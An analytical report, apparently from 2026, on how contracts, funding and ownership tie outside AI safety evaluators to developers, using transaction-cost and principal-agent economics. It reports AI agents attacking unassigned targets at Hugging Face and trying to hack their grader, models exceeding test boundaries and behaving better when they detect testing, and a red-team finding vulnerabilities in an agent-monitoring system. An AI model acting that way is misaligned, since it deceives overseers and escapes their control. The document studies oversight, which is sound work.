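# How contracts, funding and ownership tie outside AI safety evaluators to AI developers

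## Who tests AI models from outside, and on what terms

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence model tests what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well the precautions around it hold up. The companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") models, called *developers*, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they run their own evaluations. Since about 2023, some have also let outside organisations, called *evaluators*, test their models or review their safety work. These include nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, state testing bodies in the United States and Britain, and, more recently, a consulting firm. OpenAI prefers the word "assessor" to "evaluator".

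No law requires a developer to give an outside evaluator access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. So the developer usually decides who gets access, what they see and what they may publish. The arrangements range from informal favours to teams with desks in the developer's office.

### What an evaluation involves

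Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model could break into a company's network or help someone build a biological weapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. If the model proves very good at hacking, the developer can train it to refuse hacking requests from the general public. If it lies, the developer can disclose this or postpone the release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests and fixes that leads up to the decision to release.

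Test results are less conclusive than they may appear. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. It also matters who runs a test, because testers have a lot of discretion. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, notes in its report on third-party assessments that small changes to a prompt can shift a result, and that a scoring method can have biases the testing team doesn't notice.

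### Why a developer's own tests may not satisfy outsiders

A developer has an incentive to find its own model safe, because it can then sell it. Even if everyone at the developer is scrupulous, the developer still chooses what to disclose. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Readers who check the reasoning in these documents still cannot tell what Anthropic left out.

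Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to have evaluators examine the material on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions. This works only if the public has some reason to trust the evaluator, which depends a good deal on the terms of the evaluator's agreement with the developer.

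The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, describes the role of outside evaluators a little differently, listing three functions. In *confirmation*, the evaluator checks the developer's own work. It might re-run a test whose result fell just short of a danger threshold, or ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. In *robustness* work, the evaluator applies methods it chooses itself, which can include attacking the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. In *supplementation*, the evaluator provides expertise or extra labor, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the developer's internal use.

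Supplementation is useful, but the Forum says it is less about evaluating claims that a model is safe. Anyone told that "external experts" worked on a model therefore has reason to ask which of these functions they performed. The Forum also says that outside assessments complement internal processes rather than replace them, and that sufficiently independent *internal* assessors can do some of the open-ended testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes the purpose as providing additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. In both accounts, the evaluator supplies evidence and the developer decides what to do about it.

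### What an evaluator needs from the developer

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but the safeguards make it harder to measure what the model could do without them. To find problems before release, an evaluator needs access to an unreleased version, preferably one close to the version the public will get. Sometimes the evaluator also needs weaker safeguards. OpenAI (2026) explains that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower them to measure underlying capability. This access also carries risks. In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of the test. Developers therefore have security reasons to be selective about evaluators, but outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a developer is being selective for security or for convenience.

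Access is of little use to evaluators without enough time for testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. It got four, and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

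The evaluator also needs information it cannot get by prompting the model, including how the developer trained it, what internal tests found, and what worries the staff. When Anthropic asked METR to review a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Organizations disagree about how much of this information evaluators should get. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the minimum necessary, whereas METR would ideally like, for experiments on unreleased models, something comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

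The terms can also give the developer control over what the evaluator publishes. A *redaction right* lets the developer remove defined confidential information from a report, while an *approval right* lets it stop publication of all or part of the report. Even if the developer never abuses its approval right, outsiders who see no report cannot tell whether the evaluator found nothing or could not get approval to publish what it found.

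### Testing, review, investigation and audit

The work outsiders do at AI developers varies in the evidence it needs and the conclusions it can support, but news reports tend to call all of it "evaluation" or "audit".

In *capability testing*, the most familiar kind, the evaluator gives the model tasks and reports how well it did. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes tests before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Evaluators can also test a developer's safeguards. In March a METR employee published the results of three weeks of attacks on parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and reported several new vulnerabilities.

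In a *review of a risk report*, the developer writes an argument that its models pose an acceptable level of risk, and the evaluator assesses that argument. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating research and development. A review can answer questions that testing can't, such as whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. But the developer has framed the question and assembled most of the evidence, and a reviewer who never runs the tests won't catch an error in how the developer ran them.

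An *incident investigation* starts from something that has already gone wrong, so the evaluator mostly needs records. The main example is the outside inquiry into OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit carried it out. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. OpenAI deserves credit for letting the inquiry happen, but six days was a short time for so much material.

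*Audit* is the strictest of these terms. In other industries, an auditor checks a company against an agreed standard, has a right to the evidence needed, and reports to someone other than the company's management. Frontier AI lacks most of this. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, and its report does not cover auditing practices.

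In 2023, METR, then a project of the Alignment Research Center called ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Many people thought it had audited the models, but METR was unusually blunt in saying that it had not and had never claimed to. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to affect the decision to deploy. The evaluators also lacked two kinds of access they needed to reach a reliable judgement. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that they could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version it went on to release, which was better at solving problems.

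In its own history of external testing, OpenAI dates its support for "independent evaluations" of early versions to the same GPT-4 launch. Both accounts can be true. The evaluators worked for a separate organisation and used their own methods, but OpenAI could have ignored them, and they could not have told anyone.

### The range of relationships

Few agreements between developers and evaluators are public, and developers sometimes withhold even the evaluator's name. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of developers, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as well as the American and British state institutes. Another company said it used outside organisations but preferred not to identify them. The table therefore gives the usual pattern for each relationship, and individual agreements will differ.

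| Relationship | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research through the public interface | The evaluator itself | The evaluator's funders | The developer, through its terms of use | The evaluator | Either side; the developer can close the account |
| Unpaid advice or informal testing | The developer | Nobody, though the developer may give free computing credits | The developer | The developer, where a non-disclosure agreement applies | Either side, at any time |
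| Paid testing contract | The developer | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer, through an approval right | Either side, on the contract's terms |
| Access partnership | Both sides, by agreement | Donors or a government; the developer supplies access and computing | The developer | Both: the evaluator writes, the developer may redact or approve | Either side |
| Embedded team | The developer, from among willing evaluators | Donors or the developer | The developer, within the agreement | Both, as the agreement provides | Either side, unless the agreement fixes a term |
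| Developer-funded or part-owned evaluator | The developer, as funder or shareholder | The developer, at least in part | Each developer whose models it tests | The evaluator, subject to any rights of the funder or owner | The developer, by withdrawing money or selling its stake |
| In-house team | The developer, by hiring | The developer | The developer's management | The developer's management | The developer, by dismissal; staff, by resigning |
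| Evaluator with rights over the developer | A law, a regulator or a charter | Public funds or a compulsory fee | The evaluator, within its powers | The evaluator, within rules on secrecy | Neither side alone; it takes a change to the law or charter |

A developer controls access in every row except the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. "All" seems a bit too strong, because a developer that wants to benefit from a particular evaluator's reputation has to offer something in return, and the evaluator can refuse. But an evaluator that refuses loses the access its work depends on, while the developer can usually ask another evaluator.

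METR does not depend on fees from AI developers, but it needs their permission to access their models. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (the units developers use to measure model usage). Its money comes from other sources, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

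One organisation can also appear in several rows. In 2026 METR was testing models before release, reviewing risk reports and placing staff inside a developer. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic announced as an evaluator in September, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies.

Bank supervision is the familiar example of the last row. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites it as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The comparison makes the current arrangements look more independent than they are, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor.

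### The events of 2026

In *embedded evaluation*, an evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems, records or people. It went from an idea to a practice over a few months in 2026.

In the Hugging Face incident in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and, in Amodei's account, tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such episodes on 28 July, and it published the findings of the investigation at OpenAI on 26 August.

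On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities and committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a post the same day that this was a great idea and that "we will do the same" (reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded, saying that the direction was correct but the "details need working through" (quoted in The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture a few days later.

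On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic said on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic's partnerships with other evaluators were at an earlier stage and more limited, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

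OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, whereas Goodfire will help to debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. That work sounds more like a supplement to OpenAI's own than a check on anyone's claims.

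Whether these agreements keep Altman's promise is disputed. OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought it plausible that OpenAI had met the Accord, but argued that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. Amodei no longer wants to leave embedded evaluators to the companies' discretion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists them among five principles for federal or other legislation on frontier AI.

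## Why firms contract for some services and own others

A developer that wants evaluators with employee-like access could hire them, buy the organisation they work for, or keep paying outsiders for each test. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1930s, mostly in manufacturing, where a company can make a component or buy it from a supplier. *Transaction cost economics*, which grew out of this work, explains the choice by the cost of reaching agreements and keeping them working, rather than the cost of production. It provides a fairly strong argument that developers should do their safety testing in-house, but that argument doesn't consider whether the people who need to believe the results would do so.

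### Why firms exist

Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that prices don't coordinate work inside a company, where a worker moves from one department to another because somebody orders him to. Economists in the 1930s usually assumed that prices coordinate production, which left unexplained why so many people work under orders.

Coase's answer was that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going prices, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow the employer's directions within limits. This is especially useful when the buyer doesn't yet know what it will want. A developer can't know in January which of its model's behaviours will look worrying in June. When June comes, it can tell an employee to investigate them, but it would have to renegotiate with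 an outside evaluator whose contract covers a fixed set of tests.

Since giving orders saves bargaining, Coase also had to explain why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. He thought that managing gets harder as a firm grows, and that managers make more mistakes in how they use people and equipment. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. Coase also noted that people with better knowledge can sell it without joining the firm that needs it, and that "every business buys the services of a host of advisers". An AI developer with no biosecurity specialists can buy their advice, so it needs another reason to employ them.

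### When contracts stop working

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson explains which transactions are expensive to arrange by contract, a question Coase said little about. He starts from two assumptions about people. *Bounded rationality* means they try to act rationally but can foresee and calculate only so much, so every complex contract has gaps. *Opportunism* means they pursue their own interests "with guile", so somebody may exploit the gaps. He then adds *asset specificity*, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner moves it to another partner.

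Williamson shows why all three conditions matter by removing them one at a time. If people could foresee everything, a developer and an evaluator could write a contract that covered every future model and incident. If everybody kept their word, a single clause promising fair treatment would cover whatever the contract left out. If the evaluator's tools worked equally well elsewhere, it could leave a developer that treated it badly. But when foresight is limited, people may break their word, and the tools work less well elsewhere, the parties need another way to decide what the contract left open. They could go to court, but Williamson doubts that judges understand such disputes well enough, and he points out that most parties settle them without a court.

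An evaluator can put the same virology questions to any company's model, so its stock of questions is a fairly general asset. A program that reads one developer's internal logs is much more specific to that developer. So is the knowledge the evaluator's staff pick up on the job, such as how the developer trains its models and which engineer to ask about what. This knowledge changes the bargaining over time. Many suppliers can compete for the work at the start, but once one of them has invested and learned the job, the others are no longer close substitutes. Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation", and *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025) emphasises it in turning his verbal theory into a formal model.

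Uncertainty makes gaps in a contract matter more, because events the contract doesn't cover happen more often. Frequency matters because safeguards cost money to set up, however often the parties use them. An arbitration procedure would be excessive for one pre-launch test but might be worthwhile for monthly reviews. Williamson (1991), in *Strategizing, Economizing, and Economic Organization*, suggests adding ease of measurement to these factors, meaning how easily a buyer can tell whether it got what it paid for. The quality of a safety evaluation is hard to measure, because an evaluator that searched hard for dangerous behaviour and found none may submit much the same report as one that barely looked.

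### Comparing the costs

Williamson (1991) compares markets, hybrids and hierarchies. A market transaction is an arm's-length contract. In *The Governance of Contractual Relations*, a chapter of his 1985 book, Williamson uses the legal scholar Ian Macneil's description of the simplest kind, "sharp in by clear agreement; sharp out by clear performance". A hybrid is a long-term relationship, with safeguards, between separate organisations. In a hierarchy, the activity takes place inside one organisation and a manager settles disputes.

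Markets work well for changes that each party can make on its own. An evaluator that thinks of a better test can start using it, and has a strong incentive to do so because it keeps the rewards. Hierarchies have more bureaucracy and weaker incentives, but they work well for changes that people have to make together. If a developer brings a launch forward by two weeks, the testers, the engineers who provide access and the people writing the safety report all need new schedules, and a manager can impose them.

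Williamson expresses this trade-off with three cost functions, where *k* is the degree of asset specificity. M(k) is the cost of governing a transaction through the market, X(k) through a hybrid, and H(k) through a hierarchy. He assumes that

M(0) < X(0) < H(0), and M′ > X′ > H′ > 0.

The first set of inequalities means that the market is cheapest when nothing is specific, because there is no bureaucracy to pay for. The second means that all three costs rise with specificity, the market's fastest and the hierarchy's slowest. As an invented example, suppose that governing an evaluation costs 2 + 6k at arm's length, 4 + 3k in a hybrid and 7 + k in-house.

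| Specificity (k) | Arm's length | Hybrid | In-house | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | Arm's length |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | Arm's length |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | Hybrid |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 9 | In-house |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 10 | In-house |

Arm's-length contracts and hybrids cost the same when 2 + 6k = 4 + 3k, which gives k = 2/3. Hybrids and in-house testing cost the same when 4 + 3k = 7 + k, which gives k = 1.5. So the parties should contract at arm's length when k is below 2/3, use a hybrid when k is between 2/3 and 1.5, and move the work in-house when k is above 1.5.

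The middle region, where a hybrid is the cheapest choice, can disappear. Williamson notes that the hybrid must start out meaningfully cheaper than the hierarchy. In this example, if the hybrid's fixed cost were above 5 instead of 4, it would not be the cheapest at any level of specificity. Lowering the cost of setting up hybrids therefore widens the range in which they make sense. A ready-made set of terms such as the AEF-1 standard might do this, since the parties wouldn't have to negotiate every condition.

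Williamson argues that firms should try markets first, then long-term contracts and other hybrids, and bring work inside only as a last resort, for compelling reasons. Embedded evaluation is closest to a hybrid, because the evaluator's staff still answer to a separate organisation. However, hybrids need safeguards to work, and an embedded team that the developer can dismiss at any time has little protection for the large amount of knowledge it holds that is specific to that developer.

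### Hold-up

That lack of protection can stop an evaluator from investing. Suppose it can spend 30 building tools for one developer's systems. The tools are worth 50 if the two work together, but only 5 if the evaluator takes them elsewhere. The investment is worthwhile, with a net gain of 20.

But suppose the two sides negotiate terms only after the evaluator has spent the 30. If talks fail, the evaluator gets 5 and the developer gets nothing, so agreement creates an extra 45. Even if they split this gain equally, the evaluator ends up with 5 + 22.5 = 27.5, which is less than the 30 it spent. An evaluator that expects this won't build the tools, and both sides lose out.

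This is *hold-up*, and actual haggling would make it worse. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, two parties who can't easily replace each other lose part of the gain by bargaining over it. If they lost a fifth, the 45 would shrink to 36 and the evaluator would get only 23.

One remedy is to make the tools less specific. If they were worth 10 elsewhere instead of 5, the evaluator would get 10 + 20 = 30 and break even. So an evaluator without protection has a reason to build tests that work on every developer's models, even where a test fitted to one developer would find more.

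Another remedy is a promise of compensation. Ellingsen and Miettinen describe supply agreements in which the buyer's only legal obligation is to repay expenses the supplier incurred because of the agreement. Suppose the developer promises to repay 10 if it walks away. The evaluator then gets 15 if talks fail, so an even split leaves it with 37.5, which is 7.5 more than it spent. The developer still makes 12.5, and it doesn't have to pay the 10 if the two agree. Williamson discusses severance payments of this sort, along with arbitration and dealings that give both sides something to lose. He argues that a supplier with safeguards will accept a lower price than one without them.

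A developer in a stronger bargaining position can worsen an evaluator's terms without changing the payment. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so a developer would more likely offer it fewer days or narrower questions. The obvious real example is access that the developer can withdraw after the evaluator has built its tools. The simplest remedy is for the developer to reimburse the evaluator if it breaks the agreement, but METR's policy rules this out too, unless it treats such reimbursement differently from a fee.

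### Who decides what the contract leaves open

The evaluator's bad position comes largely from who owns which assets. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's summary, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1990) define ownership as *residual control rights*, the rights to decide everything about an asset that the contract doesn't. These rights give the owner bargaining power, which affects how much each side invests.

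The developer owns the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), the logs and the infrastructure. Suppose a contract gives the evaluator access to "the model" for a month. Halfway through, the developer trains a new version. The evaluator also discovers that an internal log might explain a strange result, and it wants to repeat a test with the safeguards turned off. If the contract covers none of this, the developer decides each time whether to give access. The evaluator has residual rights over its own methods and name, and can refuse to put that name to a report. But these are mainly rights to refuse, and they don't give it access to the log.

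A right can matter even if nobody uses it. In the hold-up example, the evaluator ends up with 25 plus half of what its tools would be worth without an agreement. Suppose it had a guaranteed right to keep using the tools on the developer's model if talks failed, and that this was worth 20. It would then get 35 and would make the investment. The two sides would still reach an agreement, so the evaluator would never need to use the right.

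Giving the evaluator more rights also gives the developer less reason to build good logging systems or a secure workspace for visitors, because the developer expects to share more of the benefit. Under Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, control should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more and is harder to write into a contract. No developer will hand over its weights on this basis, but a developer could let an evaluator read the logs without giving it any say in deployment.

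In Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, the parties invest too little beforehand but bargain efficiently when the time comes. Williamson thinks the bargaining is wasteful throughout the relationship. An evaluator could easily have both problems, first building too little and then spending a week of a three-week test arguing about access.

### The argument for moving testing in-house

With these pieces in place, the argument that developers should do their own testing goes roughly as follows:

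1. Good safety testing increasingly requires tools and knowledge specific to one developer.
2. Nobody can list all the necessary tests in advance, because new models bring new risks.
3. When something comes up that the contract doesn't cover, each side will press for terms that suit it.
4. Such disputes are expensive between separate organisations, especially just before a release.
5. A manager with authority over everyone involved can settle them more cheaply.
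6. An evaluation is worth the same whoever carries it out.

So as testing becomes more specific, developers should hire the evaluators or buy their organisations.

Williamson (1991), drawing on work by the economist David Teece, argues that firms also sometimes own a service rather than contract for it to keep valuable know-how from leaking, particularly when the law protects that know-how poorly. Threatening to end the relationship is a weak deterrent, because a partner that has learned the secret can keep using it. An evaluator with staff inside two competing developers raises this worry, however careful those staff are.

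Ellingsen and Miettinen point out that people haggle inside firms too, which weakens the claim that authority settles disputes with smaller losses. In their model, a supplier can do a "regular" project, which it prefers, or a "tailored" one, which the buyer prefers. If the supplier is independent, the two have to bargain whenever the tailored project is better overall. If the buyer owns the equipment and employs the supplier, they have to bargain whenever the regular project is better, because the buyer would otherwise order the tailored one. Greater bargaining losses make both arrangements worse in the same proportion, so they don't favour either. They do favour having more than one supplier, so that the buyer can turn to somebody else.

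For the diagram in their paper, Ellingsen and Miettinen assume the regular project is worth 2, the tailored project is worth either 4 or 1 depending on circumstances, and bargaining destroys a fifth of the gain at stake. If the two circumstances are equally likely, the average loss to bargaining is 0.2 when an independent supplier owns its equipment and 0.1 under full integration. The loss rises to 0.3 when the buyer owns the equipment but doesn't employ the supplier, because the two then have to bargain in both circumstances.

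This last arrangement closely resembles embedded evaluation, where the developer owns the weights and logs but doesn't employ the evaluator. In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, Ellingsen and Miettinen say more bluntly that control over assets and control over actions are "always bundled" in the best arrangement. If only the cost of bargaining mattered, embedding would be hard to defend. An evaluator can't realistically own the weights, so the developer would do better to employ the evaluator, as long as the tests the developer prefers are more valuable on average. But "valuable" here means valuable to the developer and the evaluator, and neither may gain much from the tests the public most wants.

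### The credibility objection

A safety evaluation is worth less to outsiders if the developer employs the evaluator, even when the tests and results are the same. The evaluation is partly for outsiders, who can't repeat the tests and have to decide whether to believe the report. Williamson's comparison assumes that the product stays the same when the organisation around it changes. That is reasonable for a car part, but for safety evaluations it is the premise most open to attack.

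Coase considered whether buyers might care who makes a product, but he set the question aside because firms exist even where such preferences would be negligible. That was reasonable for his purposes, but the preference is a large part of why anyone hires an outsider for safety evaluations.

In the earlier example, suppose moving an evaluation in-house destroys credibility worth 4 units. The full cost of in-house testing rises to 11 + k, which equals the hybrid's cost when 4 + 3k = 11 + k, or k = 3.5. The two costs were previously equal at k = 1.5, so the hybrid is now the better choice when k is between 1.5 and 3.5.

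The developer may not see it that way, because most of the loss falls on other people, such as customers deciding whether to rely on the model and governments deciding whether to intervene. If the developer bears only a quarter of the loss, in-house testing costs it 8 + k, and it will switch to in-house testing at k = 2. At k = 3, it pays 13 for a hybrid and 11 in-house. Moving in-house saves the developer 2 but costs everyone else a total of 3, so society is worse off by 1.

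Williamson accepts that recommendations should be based on social costs where these differ from private costs. This limits how far his theory supports integration here, since a developer's willingness to pay for an in-house team doesn't show that the team is the best arrangement overall. The gap between private and social costs would narrow if the developer bore more of the loss, perhaps because large customers refused to rely on tests by its own staff. If it bore half, the switching point would move from 2 to 2.5.

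Rules can also affect whether firms contract for a service or own it. Coase observed that a sales tax encourages firms to grow, because it falls on market transactions but not on the same transactions inside a firm. A rule that recognised only outside evaluations would instead encourage AI developers to contract for them. In his other 1991 article, *Comparative Economic Organization*, Williamson argues more generally that changes in the legal environment shift the relative costs of markets, hybrids and hierarchies.

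Bringing testing in-house needn't destroy all its credibility, particularly if outsiders can repeat the tests on the released model. Credibility with outsiders matters little when a developer tests a model for its own information. A team deciding whether to change a training run mostly needs a fast and accurate answer. Developers can also combine in-house and outside testing. Williamson mentions in a footnote that a firm sometimes benefits from making and buying the same thing, because each source disciplines the other. In-house testers could do most of the work that helps the developer improve its model, while outsiders confirm the claims it makes in public.

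Hybrids may lose some credibility as well. If embedding an evaluator in the developer's office reduced credibility by 1 unit, the point at which society would switch to in-house testing would fall from 3.5 to 3.

On the other hand, a fixed loss of 4 may favor in-house testing too much. The most specific evaluations tend to rely on confidential logs and interviews, which are the hardest for outsiders to check, so the credibility loss could rise with specificity. If the loss were 2k instead of 4, in-house testing would cost 7 + 3k, which is 3 more than the hybrid at every level of specificity, and moving in-house would never be better for society. The comparison seems to depend mainly on whether the loss grows in this way, which the theory does not settle.

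### What the theory can't settle

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) acknowledged that the idea of transaction costs had acquired a "well deserved bad name" because one could invoke some transaction cost to explain almost anything after the fact. His solution was to derive predictions from features of transactions that researchers can observe, above all asset specificity. Researchers test whether firms choose the arrangements these features predict, and rarely try to measure transaction costs directly.

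Ellingsen and Miettinen consider the theory empirically successful by this standard, especially on whether firms make or buy their inputs. The same kind of study would be hard to run on AI evaluators because there are only a few relationships to compare, some began within weeks of each other, and most of the contracts are private. Williamson also relied on competition to weed out inefficient arrangements, but over roughly five to ten years, and embedded evaluation is far too new for its survival or disappearance to show much. Competition between developers would also favour whatever is cheapest for developers, which is the wrong test if they bear only part of the credibility loss.

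Somebody would also have to measure specificity, and one natural way is to estimate what an evaluator would lose by moving to another developer. The tools in the hold-up example fall in value from 50 to 5 when moved, so they are 90% specific. METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it could record how much of its software it reuses at OpenAI and how long its staff take to become equally productive there. A full measure would also include the developer's losses, such as the weeks it would need to brief and clear a replacement. If the evaluator would lose a lot from ending the relationship and the developer very little, they aren't mutually dependent in the way Williamson's theory supposes, and the evaluator needs protection more than the developer needs integration.

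Even good figures of this kind wouldn't determine where firms switch from one arrangement to another, because the k in the cost curves is an index with no natural unit, and "90% specific" doesn't convert into a particular value of k. The curves also leave out the possibility that an evaluator softens its findings to keep a client, which principal-agent theory addresses.

The credibility loss might be easier to estimate than specificity. Researchers could show corporate customers and government officials the same evaluation report, varying only whether it is attributed to the developer's staff, an embedded team or an arm's-length evaluator, and ask what they would be willing to do based on it. Using reports that rely more or less on confidential evidence would also help show whether the loss grows with specificity.

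## Whom the evaluator works for

Whether an evaluator reports what it finds is a question for *principal-agent theory*. A principal wants a task done, and an agent does it with information the principal lacks. The agent can therefore cut corners or distort the truth, so the principal has to arrange the job so that honest work is the agent's best option. In AI evaluations, it isn't obvious who the principal is.

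### Four candidates

On paper, the evaluator usually works for the developer, which gives the evaluator access and agrees the scope of the work. An evaluator that reported its findings only to the developer would then have done its job, as a consultant does. A pilot review in the summer of 2026 came fairly close to this. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and OpenAI received the full report while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

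People within a developer also have different interests. The chief executive may want outsiders to check a monitoring system because the team that built it has little wish to find fault with it. The evaluator then works for management and checks the work of a team that has reason to hide any faults.

Donors are the second candidate, at least for METR, and they can stop giving if they lose confidence in the work. The third is the state, which pays the staff of the American and British testing institutes. But a government has its own aims. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone. A state evaluator whose government doesn't want to slow the industry may feel pressure even though no developer pays it.

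The last candidate is the public, which bears much of the risk if a model is dangerous. Anthropic has described its evaluators as examining confidential material on the public's behalf. But the public didn't hire them, doesn't pay them and can't dismiss them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" CNBC found that nobody had settled that question or decided who the evaluators would report to.

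The theory is most informative about the case where the public is the principal. Developers suggest that this is the case when they cite outside evaluations as a reason to trust them.

### The supervisor's choice

The simplest principal-agent models have two parties. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal article 1986) adds a supervisor between them. The principal sees what the agent produces but not how hard it worked or how favourable its circumstances were. An agent in favourable circumstances therefore has a reason to pretend they were poor and do less work for the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the real circumstances, which it can hide but can't fabricate.

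When the proof would hurt the agent, the agent has a reason to offer the supervisor something for claiming to have found nothing. This is *collusion*, and the principal can prevent it only if

reward for reporting − reward for silence ≥ what the agent would give for silence.

Suppose the agent would pay up to 20 to conceal bad news. The principal must then pay the supervisor at least 20 more for reporting bad news than for reporting none. If the supervisor finds proof of bad news a quarter of the time, this costs the principal 5 on average. If half of a bribe's value is lost because the agent and supervisor have to disguise it, an extra 10 is enough.

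The principal can also change the agent's contract so that the agent gains less from concealment. If concealment were worth only 8, the principal could offer the supervisor 8, but the agent would typically have less reason to work hard. A principal that plans for collusion in these ways may never see a bribe, but the possibility of one still leaves it worse off.

In AI evaluation, the developer is the agent and the evaluator is the supervisor. The proof might be a log of the model bypassing a safeguard that the developer has called reliable. Neither side has to propose a deal, because the developer can keep inviting evaluators whose reports cause it little trouble, and the evaluators can notice this.

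Collusion can also start before the supervisor has found anything. In Tirole's model the supervisor suppresses what it has found, but in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) also let the agent pay the supervisor to stop looking. They show that the principal can ignore this second kind of collusion when supervision is likely to turn up information at low cost. Evaluating a frontier model is expensive, so this kind of collusion remains a concern. An evaluator might accept a scope that leaves out the training records, test diligently within it, and truthfully report no serious problems.

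### Why the public can't match the developer

The public currently gives evaluators almost nothing extra for reporting bad news, beyond some attention and gratitude. By Tirole's condition, even a small favour from the developer could be enough to keep an evaluator silent.

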